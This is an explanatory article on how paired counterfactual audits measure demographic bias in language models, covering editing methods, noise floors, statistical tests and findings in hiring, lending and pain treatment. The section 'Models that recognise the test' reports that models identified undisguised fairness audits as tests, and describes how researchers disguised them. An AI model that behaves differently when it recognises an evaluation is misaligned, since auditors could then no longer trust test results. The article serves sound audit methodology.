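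A language model can repair such contradictions, but it may change too much. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) compares swapping only the attribute in tabular records with a version in which a language model also changes whatever it predicts the attribute would have affected. The second version is closer to the causal test, but its causal model is the language model's unstated guess about those effects.

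Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison of text-editing methods in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*. They tried four ways of removing references to Islam from 200 harmless online comments: deleting words on a list, replacing them with Christian equivalents, using an automatic editor called Polyjuice, and asking Google's LaMDA language model for a rewrite. Three of the researchers rated the results without being told which method had produced them. A usable rewrite had to be fluent, free of references to Islam, equally harmless and reasonably close in meaning to the original.

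| Method | Fluent | No reference left | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 46.6% | 87.6% | 33.0% |
| Word substitution | 96.5% | 88.7% | 84.5% |
| Polyjuice | 71.2% | 15.4% | 10.5% |
| LaMDA rewriting | 95.7% | 71.1% | 62.3% |

Deletion often broke the grammar. In one comment about what an article had failed to mention, it left three pairs of empty quotation marks. Substitution did best here, but on small samples of comments about Judaism, gay people and transgender people it did no better than rewriting. It also stays close to the original subject. "Cisgender athletes", for example, still brings transgender athletes to mind, because people rarely use the phrase otherwise. Replacing Islam with Christianity lowered a commercial classifier's toxicity score by 0.08 on average, while LaMDA's rewrites lowered it by 0.15. The comparison is rough because the two averages cover different sets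 of usable comments. But a classifier that gives higher toxicity scores to comments about any religion could pass the substitution test and fail the rewriting test.

LaMDA's main weakness was that many of its rewrites still referred to Islam, but it also made unrequested changes. In the paper's opening example, it turned a comment about headscarves and Muslim women into one about yarmulkes and Jewish men, which changes sex as well as religion. It also corrected a grammatical error. Newer methods are stricter. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) instructs the editing model to leave everything else unchanged, including awkward phrasing, and allows it to mark an edit as impossible. A second model checks each rewrite. If a rewrite fails, a third model tries once to correct it before the researchers discard it. A drawback of discarding failures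 is that the remaining texts are probably the easier ones to edit.

### Artefacts of templates

A grammatical template can still give misleading results. In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) filled sentences such as "A ___ cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons" with the names of six racial groups and had language models classify the sentiment. On one of their three sets of templates, most models misclassified positive or neutral sentences about White people as negative significantly more often than the average for all groups.

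The researchers doubt that this is real bias against White people. American writers often mention that someone is Black but usually don't mention that someone is White, a pattern linguists call markedness. Models may therefore make more mistakes on "White cartoonist" simply because the phrase is unusual. The study did not test this explanation directly, but it is consistent with the same result appearing in several families of models. If the explanation is right, such templates can create the appearance of bias where there is none. They can also hide real bias, because an artificially bad result for White people makes another group's disadvantage look smaller.

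The wording around the blank also affects results. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) asked models to rate places on qualities such as the intelligence of their inhabitants. When the researchers reversed the rating scale, GPT-6 Luna's refusals on the intelligence question rose from 10% to 61%, although its measured bias did not depend on the original wording. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), replacing template sentences with more natural paraphrases roughly halved the measured separation between groups inside the models. Testers should use several templates and include some natural text.

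### Checking the pair and fixing the expected result

*Qistas* (2026), a protocol for fairness tests, includes a checklist for writing pairs. Only one variable may change, everything else must be identical to the last byte, and each version must read naturally on its own. These requirements can conflict. "White cartoonist" and "Black cartoonist" meet the first two, but people rarely write "white cartoonist," so that version reads less naturally. The loan application meets all three, and a simple file comparison can confirm that the two copies differ only in the name.

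Pairs that differ in dialect need a human check because the whole text changes. Tonneau and colleagues assembled their dialect questions from 546 translated fragments. A native speaker reviewed all of them and found that only two needed correction. The translation still sometimes changed more than grammar, for example by turning "Chicago" into "Chi-Town".

The last step is to decide what will count as a failure. Parziale and colleagues built this into CAFFE, a framework that borrows the structure of a test case from software engineering. The loan test would look like this, with thresholds chosen for illustration:

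| Part of the test case | Loan example |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the prompt | Approve or refuse a loan and set a rate tier |
| Earlier conversation | None |
| Model and settings | Exact version and temperature (how random its answers are) |
| Prompts | 200 applications, each under one Black and one White name, drawn from five per group |
| Expected result | Flip rate of at most 5% and net gap of at most 2 points |
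| Actual result and verdict | Left blank until the run |

The tester can choose sensible thresholds only after finding out how often the model changes its answer to an unchanged application.

CAFFE can also write the prompts. The researchers turned each of 1,508 pairs of stereotyped sentences into a topic, a disadvantaged group and an advantaged group. GPT-4o mini then wrote pairs of prompts about each topic for four purposes, such as asking a question or requesting a recommendation. The researchers settled on 12 pairs per topic and purpose, or 72,384 in total, because further prompts added little new vocabulary. *SCOPE* (2026), a public dataset of the same kind, has 120,640 pairs.

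CAFFE's verdicts are less convincing than its format. A pair fails if its two answers score below 0.9 for similarity, where 1 means identical. With a measure based on which words occur together, 75% of a sample of pairs failed for GPT-4o mini, 88% for Mistral-7B and 93% for Llama-2. With a measure based on a neural language model, at most about 6% failed for GPT-4o mini and under 10% for the others. The researchers chose the first measure because it flagged the most failures, which makes sense only if most differences are unfair. But one of their own examples is a pair of questions about how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men and of straight men, and good answers to the two should differ. They also collected only one answer per prompt from each model, so ordinary variation between answers counts as unfairness too.

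For the same reasons, a higher failure rate does not prove better detection. On toxicity tasks, Llama-2 failed 94% of cases under CAFFE, against about 32% under an earlier framework, but nobody had established which pairs were really unfair. The threshold matters as much as the measure. When GPT-4o mini answered questions, 71% of pairs had a similarity below 0.9, but the median was 0.825, so fewer than half would have failed at the 0.7 used in the researchers' worked example. The loan test needs no similarity measure, because its answers are a yes or no and a number.

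## Separating bias from the model's general instability

Suppose the lender finds in the loan test that changing the name changes the decision in 10% of pairs. Some of those changes may have nothing to do with race. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so a model can approve an application on one run and refuse the identical application on the next. Changing a name also changes the text, and models often react to irrelevant changes in wording. A tester therefore needs two noise floors, one for how often the decision changes when the model receives the same prompt again and one for how often it changes when the tester rewords the prompt without changing its meaning.

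### Repeating the same prompt

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often models make different decisions when they repeatedly work through the same patient's case in stages, from triage to prescribing. They wrote 16 fictional cases, ran each one ten times with the same description of the patient, and recorded six yes/no actions per run. Comparing each action across the 45 possible pairs of runs per case gave 4,320 comparisons. For the main model, which the software reported as Claude Haiku 4.5, the two runs differed in 374 comparisons (8.7%).

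The rate depended on the action: it was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for advising caution, and this vagueness may explain part of the higher rate. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and the two smallest models of known size had the lowest and highest rates. A tester therefore can't safely apply a noise floor measured on one model or decision to another.

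The team's pilot shows why a bias test needs a noise floor. With four cases and one run of each, describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid (US public insurance for people on low incomes) changed 6 of 24 actions, while repeating the reference description changed 5. Without the second figure, the first would have looked like evidence of bias. Both figures are rough, because one prompt in the reference runs had extra wording.

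One way to reduce this instability is to set the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the most likely next word. At that setting, three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer always gave the same answer to the same prompt, and the fourth's answers varied 89% less. A model hosted by a commercial provider still gave different answers in 2.3% of comparisons. Small rounding differences, which depend on what else the server is processing, can cause this. A test at temperature 0 may also misrepresent a system that runs at a higher setting. If changing a name raises the chance of approval from 49% to 51%, it changes the decision every time at temperature 0 but raises approvals by only 2 percentage points in normal use.

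Other remedies are also only partial. Taking the majority answer from five runs removed 39% of the main model's disagreement. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* used the same seed (a number that fixes the model's random choices) for both sides of each pair, but some providers don't accept seeds.

Even a well-measured noise floor needs careful reading. Let $p$ be the chance that the model approves an application under the first name and $q$ the chance under the second. Two runs under the first name disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. One run under each name disagrees with probability

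$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[2p(1-p)+2q(1-q)\right]+(q-p)^2$$

The noise floor for a name is the rate at which repeated runs under that name disagree. The flip rate between two names equals the average of their noise floors plus the square of the difference in their chances of approval, so a 10-point difference raises the flip rate only one point above that average. The tester also has to measure the noise floor under both names. Suppose the model approves an application in 50% of runs under one name and 90% under the other. The flip rate is 50%, the same as the noise floor under the first name. The floor under the second name is 18%, so the average is 34%, and the flip rate exceeds it by 16 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues stress that a flip rate close to the noise floor is not evidence of equal treatment.

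### Rewording the prompt

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue that repeating the prompt is too weak a control because it leaves the text unchanged. They compare each edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of tokens. In one example, a 28-year-old woman asks why her arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. Changing her sex alters one of the 58 tokens, and so does the matching paraphrase, which changes a "somewhat" intense ache to a "fairly" intense one.

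Paraphrases that change more of the text also change more of the model's answers. When paraphrases altered 5% of the tokens, Llama-3.1 8B changed its advice on whether patients could manage at home in 6% of cases, compared with 14% when paraphrases altered 60%. If the paraphrases change far more text than the demographic swap does, almost any demographic effect will look small by comparison.

Yang and colleagues tried the method on 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, after removing those where the patient's sex was relevant. Swapping the sex changed 14.9% of the answers of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Paraphrasing changed 14.1%, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 27% of the time (p = 0.27). A 70-billion-parameter model changed fewer answers overall, but swapping the sex changed slightly more of them than paraphrasing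 did (7.4% against 6.0%, p = 0.04).

### A hundred changed decisions in a thousand pairs

Suppose the lender tests 1,000 different applications, each under one White and one Black name. In 60 pairs the model approves only the applicant with the White name, and in 40 only the applicant with the Black name. The flip rate is 10% and the net gap is 2 points. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes/no data, sets aside the 900 pairs in which the decisions match. If names made no difference, each of the other 100 would be equally likely to go either way. With $b$ changes in one direction and $c$ in the other, the test statistic is

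$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(60-40)^2}{60+40}=4.0$$

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

A result this close to the threshold depends on the version of the test. The exact version gives 0.057 for the same data. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several versions across 9,595 scenarios and found that the exact one is too conservative and misses real differences. They recommend the mid-p test, a corrected form that gives 0.046 here, but the evidence of bias is weak with either version.

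Suppose the lender also rewords each application, changing as little text as the name swap does, and 9.5% of decisions change. The name swap changed only 0.5 percentage points more, a difference easily explained by chance. The lender can no longer conclude that the model is especially sensitive to names. The 5% limit on flips in the earlier loan test would also be useless for this model, because harmless rewording alone would exceed it.

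But the 2-point net gap remains. Random instability should push about as many decisions one way as the other, so it doesn't create a gap on average, though it makes one harder to detect. If every applicant's chance of approval were 2 points higher under the White name, the formula above would add only $0.02^2$, or 0.04 percentage points, to the flip rate.

The lender should therefore also check the direction of the paraphrase results. If rewording turned 48 refusals into approvals and 47 approvals into refusals, it had almost no net effect, and the net gap for names is still weak evidence of bias. If it turned 37 refusals into approvals and 58 approvals into refusals, rewording alone produced a gap of 2.1 points, perhaps because the original phrasing makes approval more likely, and the gap for names is unremarkable.

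McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent. If the lender had used 200 applications with five pairs of names each, the five results for one application would tend to be alike, and the p-value would be too small. To avoid this problem, the pain-management audit averaged the results within each case before testing in its larger study. With this method, a few cases can never provide strong evidence, however many answers the researchers collect. With six cases, the smallest p-value the audit's test could give was 0.031.

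Real effects can also cancel each other out. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated 300 cases in which a change of description moved the chance of an action by 10 points. McNemar's test detected the effect 94% of the time when every shift was in the same direction, but 5% of the time, about its allowed false-alarm rate, when half the cases shifted up and half down. The flip rates were nearly the same, at 12.2% and 11.7%. To find effects that cancel, a tester has to analyse different kinds of case separately, or run each case many times under both descriptions.

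### Measures that use probabilities

Flip rates and net gaps are based only on the model's final decisions. If changing a name lowers the probability of a "yes" from 95% to 85%, "yes" is still the more likely answer, so the decision doesn't flip at temperature 0. A tester who can see the model's probabilities can measure the drop directly.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the model's probabilities for the possible answers before and after the edit, and let $M$ be the average of the two. Then

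$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)}+\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)}$$

The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. The fall from 95% to 85% gives about 0.02, and so would a rise from 85% to 95%.

A signed regression coefficient keeps the direction. It uses log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which are 0 for a probability of 50% and grow without limit as the model becomes surer. Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in log-odds in pair $i$. Let $d_i$ be $+1$ if the edit turned a man into a woman and $-1$ if it turned a woman into a man. The tester fits

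$$\Delta_i=\beta d_i+\varepsilon_i$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the change that the edit's direction does not explain. The estimate of $\beta$ is simply the average change, with the sign reversed for edits from woman to man. In the example, the log-odds fall from 2.94 to 1.73. If the edit turned a man into a woman, the pair contributes −1.21.

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
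|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Share of decisions that change | Direction, and any shift too small to change a decision |
| Net gap | Balance of changes in the two directions | Opposing effects, and any shift too small to change a decision |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | Size of the change in probabilities | Direction |
| Signed regression coefficient | Average change in one direction | Opposing effects, and whether any decision changes |

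In simulations by Yang and colleagues, the divergence reliably detected moderate effects in conditions where the flip rate did little better than chance. The difference between the two measures was greatest when a model gave nearly everyone the same answer, because few decisions were then close enough to flip.

### Earlier findings retested

Yang and colleagues used paraphrases to re-examine several published results, including one from MedPerturb, a set of patient descriptions. Its developers had concluded that changes of gender and writing style affect models more than they affect clinicians. In the re-analysis, two Llama-3.1 models answered three questions about each of 100 descriptions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should visit a clinic, and whether they needed resources such as lab tests. The four edits were swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding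 hesitant phrases such as "I think", and adding exclamations and words such as "really". Combining the four edits with three questions, two models and five measures of change gave 120 tests.

Only five were significant after correction for the number of tests, all for the exclamatory style on the smaller model and none for gender. The style edit typically changed about half as many tokens as the original text contained, and sometimes several times as many. Even those five results are open to some doubt, because the paraphrases often changed fewer tokens than the largest style edits, which makes the edit look more influential than it is. For the gender edits, 98% of the paraphrases closely matched the size of the edit.

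Repeated sampling would have led to a different conclusion. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than repetition did, but 12 of those 14 were not significant when compared with paraphrases. The two comparisons used different statistics and different controls, so wording may not explain the whole drop.

Yang and colleagues took 70 scenarios from DiscrimEval, an earlier test of discrimination in high-stakes decisions, and compared a white 60-year-old man with 14 other profiles. On the larger Llama model, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of a favourable answer by 1.00 on average, which would raise a 50% chance to 73%. But none of the 14 contrasts exceeded the effect of paraphrasing on any of the five measures, for either model.

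The re-analysis shows that the profiles changed the answers no more than rewording did. But none of its five measures shows which profile the model favours, so it doesn't rule out that the changes for one group mostly went the same way. Suppose a paraphrase raises half the scores by one unit and lowers the rest by one unit, while a change of race raises them all by one. The changes are equally large, but only the change of race shows a consistent preference.

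In an experiment with 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses, the direction of the changes revealed a bias that counting changed answers barely detected. Yang and colleagues asked two Qwen3 models to name each person's profession. Changing a man into a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models, too consistently to be chance. But the gender swap flipped at most 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did. Most probabilities were so close to 0% or 100% that a shift of 0.5 in log-odds didn't change the answer, although it would lower a 50% probability to 38%. In a smaller sample of 1,724 biographies, the extra flips on one model were no longer significant (p = 0.09), while the regression found the same bias as before. Hardly anyone's classification changed, so the bias is nearly harmless in this task. It could matter more if an employer used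 such scores to rank nearly equal candidates.

Their retest of Q-Pain, a set of cases about pain treatment, is harder to interpret. GPT-2 Large, an old model, treated demographic groups significantly differently in 5 of 28 comparisons. In four of the five, paraphrasing also had a significant effect. This suggests that general instability may explain those differences, but two effects can both be significant and still differ in size or direction. A separate regression comparing Asian and White patients directly showed a disadvantage for Asian patients when the control was an irrelevant extra sentence, but not when it was a matched paraphrase.

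To check whether the method was too strict to find anything, the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller Llama model changed its answer in 87% of cases, 84 points more than after paraphrasing. The researchers also added one year to the patient's age, which should not affect the answer to that question. This change had no larger effect than paraphrasing on four of the five measures, and the result on the fifth was borderline (p = 0.046).

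### Limits of the paraphrase control

A paraphrase may change the meaning. In a medical note, "fairly intense" may suggest slightly more pain than "somewhat intense", and a model that reacts to this difference is working correctly. Counting that reaction as noise makes the noise floor too high, which can hide real bias. Small samples can hide it as well. With 100 patient descriptions or 70 decisions, a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out sizeable effects.

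The most sensitive measures also need the model's output probabilities. Some providers don't release them, and the probability of the next word means little when the answer is several paragraphs long. A tester can instead run each prompt many times and count how often each answer appears, but this multiplies the cost.

A model's sensitivity to wording can itself be unfair. If the model refuses a loan because of a harmless phrase, the applicant loses the loan for no good reason, even though the refusal isn't discrimination in the usual sense. This sensitivity can also create gaps between groups that write differently, as apparently happened with OLMo2 and dialect.

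### Making a null result informative

A tester who compares many groups on many outcomes will find some differences by chance. If none of the edits in the 120 MedPerturb tests had any effect, about six would still have fallen below 0.05. Corrections for multiple comparisons prevent this by setting a stricter threshold. Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.030 and 0.200:

- **Bonferroni** divides 0.05 by the number of tests. The threshold is 0.01 and one result survives.
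- **Holm** compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first failure. Two results survive. Like Bonferroni, it keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%.
- **Benjamini-Hochberg** compares the $k$-th smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05k/m$ and keeps everything up to the largest that passes. Four results survive. It limits the expected share of false positives among the findings and accepts that there may be a few.

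The lender's p-value of 0.046 would not be significant after Bonferroni's correction if the lender had tested even one other group. How testers group their tests can therefore determine whether a result is significant, and *Qistas* requires them to declare the groupings in advance.

Corrections reduce false alarms, but they also make real differences easier to miss. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that a non-significant result may mean that any difference is negligible or that the data are too few or too noisy to show it. An equivalence test can distinguish these cases. The tester chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a difference beyond the margin in either direction. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies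 entirely inside the margin.

In the loan example, the net gap of 2 points has a standard error of about 1 point, so the 90% interval runs from 0.4 to 3.6 points. With a margin of 5 points, the lender can conclude that the gap is small enough to ignore, even though it is statistically different from zero. With the 2-point limit from the earlier loan test, the lender can't conclude that the model complies. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) gives a formula for the sample size needed. To have an 80% chance of confirming that the gap is within 2 points when the true gap is zero and 10% of decisions flip, the lender would need about 2,140 pairs. If only 5% flipped, half as many would be enough, so a less stable model takes more pairs to clear.

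The choice of margin matters as much as the data. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) proposes setting the margin at the tolerance regulators already allow. This also solves a problem with very large datasets, where an ordinary significance test flags even trivial gaps. However, a study may be unable to show that a difference falls within a narrow margin. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) put the same requests to a fixed version of GPT-4.1 a year apart and looked for changes in nine contrasts. It could rule out a change of 0.2 standard deviations in five of them, but could not rule out a change of 0.1 in any.

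Testers can also report the smallest difference their test would detect 80% of the time, which is about 2.8 standard errors. For the lender, that is 2.8 points, and the test would miss a true 2-point gap about half the time.

A more direct check is to plant a disparity of known size and see whether the analysis finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, did this with rankings of emergency patients. Their analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 at 0.48 (95% interval 0.33 to 0.62). It estimated one of 0.10 at 0.08, but the interval ran from −0.07 to 0.22, so the analysis could not distinguish it from zero. The analysis was reliable only for disparities of 0.25 or more, and the disparities in dispute were smaller. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied mainly on equivalence tests, with margins they had set beforehand at the size of the disparities an earlier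 study had reported.

Planting a disparity in the rankings tests the statistics but not whether the model detected the names. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that weak recognition of names could also explain small differences. Asking a model whether the patient is male tests whether it can detect the cue, but doesn't show that it uses the cue in its decisions.

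## What paired audits have found in hiring, lending and medicine

Audits of language models can be compared with experiments on human employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Most applications got no reply, so the gap was only about 3 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, later sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US employers. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points.

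That average was a poor guide to any one employer, because the racial gap had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across companies. The gap between men and women was not significant on average, but its standard deviation was 2.7 points, so some employers favoured men and others favoured women.

### A gap that changed direction

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023), from Anthropic, which develops Claude, was one of the first broad audits of a language model. The team had a language model write 70 yes/no questions about decisions such as loans, job offers, visas and organ transplants, in which "yes" was always good for the person described. Filling in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups gave 9,450 prompts, called DiscrimEval. The team then compared the log-odds of a "yes" for each group with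 those for a white 60-year-old man.

Claude 2.0 leaned the opposite way from human employers on race. It favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group, though it was less favourable to people over 60. When names replaced the explicit labels, the racial advantages shrank, and the one for Black people was no longer significant. Rewriting the questions in other styles changed the size of the gaps but not their direction. Telling the model that discrimination is illegal, or that it should ignore demographic details, reduced the average gap to about 0.15 in log-odds, which would raise a 50% chance to 54%. (These are the scenarios that Yang and colleagues later retested with paraphrases.)

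*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (June 2026) resembled the experiments on employers more closely. To test for racial bias, its researchers gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real US job postings and asked for a yes or no on each application. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, called back only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The net gap of 2.12 percentage points is almost identical to the one Kline and colleagues measured, although such gaps are hard to compare when overall callback rates differ.

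None of the 13 models released in 2024 or later significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results lose significance after a Bonferroni correction for the number of models. Most of the newer models also favoured women. Some examples:

| Model | Racial gap (positive favours White names) | Gender gap (positive favours men) |
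|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

Llama-3.1-8B had the largest racial gap, 3.01 points in favour of Black names. It made different decisions in 15% of pairs, favouring the Black-named applicant in about 2,180 and the White-named applicant in 1,460.

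Audits of different generations of models can therefore disagree and both be correct. But the evidence here for an early preference for White names comes from a single model. Claude 2.0, also from 2023, showed no such preference, so the developer may matter as much as the year.

Two other projects found preferences in the same direction as those of the newer models. In a study described by Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online publication, Prasanna Tambe and colleagues changed the names and pronouns in job candidates' résumés and interview transcripts. Eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rated women and racial minorities slightly higher than White men, often by a few percentage points. The gaps persisted when the researchers reworded the prompts, left out the transcripts, or described the district as predominantly White instead of diverse.

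Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, asked 20 models to choose between a man and a woman based on two documents, such as mortgage applications. Each model saw every pair of documents twice, with the genders swapped, so a model that ignored gender would choose women half the time. When being chosen benefited the person, the models chose women 56.4% of the time. The preference was significant in every such scenario, including mortgages, except the two medical ones. Removing the gender label but leaving the names reduced the figure to 54.1%. Racial differences were tiny and disappeared when names were the only cue.

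When being chosen was bad for the person, as with layoffs or evictions, the models chose men 51.3% of the time. A general preference for women should have protected them from layoffs about as much as it helped them get promotions. The models' choices seem instead to have depended on the kind of question.

### Names favoured, dialect penalised

In audits of hireability judgements, the choice of cue can strongly affect the result. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) had 19 models answer yes/no questions about short texts. One experiment presented 211 biographical sketches under different names. All 19 models judged people with Black names more hireable than people with White names, by 3.1 points on average. The advantage for Arab names was 7.6 points.

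In the other experiment, people introduced themselves with the same content in either standard American English or African American Vernacular English. All 19 models rated the writers who used African American Vernacular English as less hireable, by 30.5 points on average, a penalty about ten times the size of the advantage for Black names.

The dialect result rests on only 15 pairs of introductions. Törnberg didn't test any other non-standard dialect, so the models may have been penalising any departure from standard written English rather than Black speech in particular.

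The direction of the bias in the names experiment also depended on the question. The models rated people with typically Black names as more hireable, but 18 of the 19 rated them as less self-disciplined, by 6 points on average across all the models. An employer who asked for a personality profile instead of a hiring recommendation would therefore see a disadvantage for Black applicants rather than an advantage.

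### Realistic prompts

Most audits use short, plain prompts, but a real recruiter's instructions may include a page about the company. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether this added detail affects bias. They changed the names on 111 real résumés from IT workers and included one of four instructions not to discriminate in every prompt. With simple prompts, interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points for all four open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download).

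The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Women also gained an advantage over men, though usually a smaller one.

The researchers suspected that phrases such as "people from all backgrounds" in Meta's description were responsible, but the gaps stayed about the same when they removed all such language. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the gap, but it returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. This is possibly because a stricter standard makes more candidates borderline, and a small preference can change the decision in borderline cases. The comparison is imperfect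 because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under the stricter standard and the researchers had to replace it with an older version.

Reading the models' reasoning didn't reveal the bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often, and it changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed. Its written reasoning for those résumés never mentioned race or gender.

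Karvonen and Marks also removed the names and added one line about an alumni group. The open-weight models favoured candidates connected with Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those connected with Georgetown or Emory. A college can signal many things besides race, so the researchers examined how the models represented race internally. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, and they found the direction in which those numbers differed between prompts about Black and White people. They then moved every representation to the midpoint along that direction, and did the same for gender. This greatly reduced the gap between colleges, even though the prompts used to find the direction were unrelated and never mentioned these colleges. The result is good evidence that the models were reacting at least partly to race.

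The same intervention kept the gaps below 2.5 points in every realistic setting tested. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than half a point for two of the models, but by 3.7 points for the smallest one.

### Rating, ranking and list position

Results may also depend on whether models assess cases separately or together. Lukk (2026) reported that models deciding who should receive charitable aid favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Rozado cites a study in which models preferred women when choosing between two résumés but treated men and women almost equally when assessing each résumé separately.

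Vohra and Ravikiran (September 2026) tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, using 12 base profiles in each field. Each model rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes/no decisions, and ranked groups of four. None of the 36 planned contrasts (three fields × three formats × four demographic comparisons) was significant after correction.

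The results for hiring were the most precise. Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than White applicants' (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092), about half the difference that Lukk found. Their callback rate was 0.2 points lower (interval 0.5 lower to 0.2 higher). After adding more rankings, the researchers could rule out a penalty for Black applicants larger than 0.052 places in a list of four. The largest ranking penalty Lukk found was 0.067 places, and the researchers couldn't rule out a penalty of that size in lending or triage.

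As a result, there is much less evidence on lending than on hiring. The audits that cover lending use short fictional files and mostly treat loans as one scenario among many.

Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places. This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on rankings, although the data don't establish which is larger. In Rozado's experiment, models chose the first-listed person 57.2% of the time when the outcome was good, so order mattered about as much as gender. An auditor can cancel this effect by giving each group every position equally often. But an employer who lists applicants alphabetically or in order of arrival gives the advantage to whoever is near the top.

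### Models that recognise the test

A model might behave well because it recognises an audit. To check this, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had received earlier, this time in a new session, and asked what the request was for. When the request contained one application under four names associated with different races, the models always picked the option that described a fairness test. When asked to answer in their own words, they described it as a fairness test 89% of the time. They had also ranked the four applicants equally every time.

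The models may have ranked the four applicants equal simply because the applications were otherwise identical and the instructions allowed ties. They also ranked all four equal when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and they called those requests fairness tests just as often, so the ties don't establish a hidden preference.

The researchers therefore disguised the test by giving the four applicants different qualifications and balancing these across races over many requests. When the models answered in their own words, they now called only 2% of requests fairness tests. When they chose from a list of options, they called 70% fairness tests, but they also chose that label for 74% of control requests with no racial difference, so the list itself was prompting the answer. All the ranking results above come from the disguised test, so the models' recognizing a test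 can't easily explain why the researchers found no significant racial gap in rankings. It could still have affected the ratings and yes/no decisions.

### Pain treatment

In US emergency departments, White patients have been more likely than other patients to receive opioids for pain. The original Q-Pain audit found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients differently by race and gender. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (November 2026) repeated the audit on 17 newer models, some in several configurations, such as with reasoning on and off. The models assessed Q-Pain's 50 cases and six new ones. The researchers used explicit labels or names to signal race and sex, and compared a White man with patients of seven other combinations.

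Of 1,386 comparisons, 25 had p-values below 0.05, and none remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. The pain ratings are strong evidence of similar treatment, because every difference was equivalent to zero within one point on a scale from 0 to 10. On the Q-Pain cases, all but one of 238 differences were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point.

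The evidence on opioids is weaker. In 9 of 238 comparisons, the researchers could not rule out a 10-point difference in how often a model offered an opioid. A smaller study of four models in the same paper could not rule out differences of about 20 points. More than half of the configurations tested on the Q-Pain cases offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so many cases may have been too clear-cut to reveal a bias.

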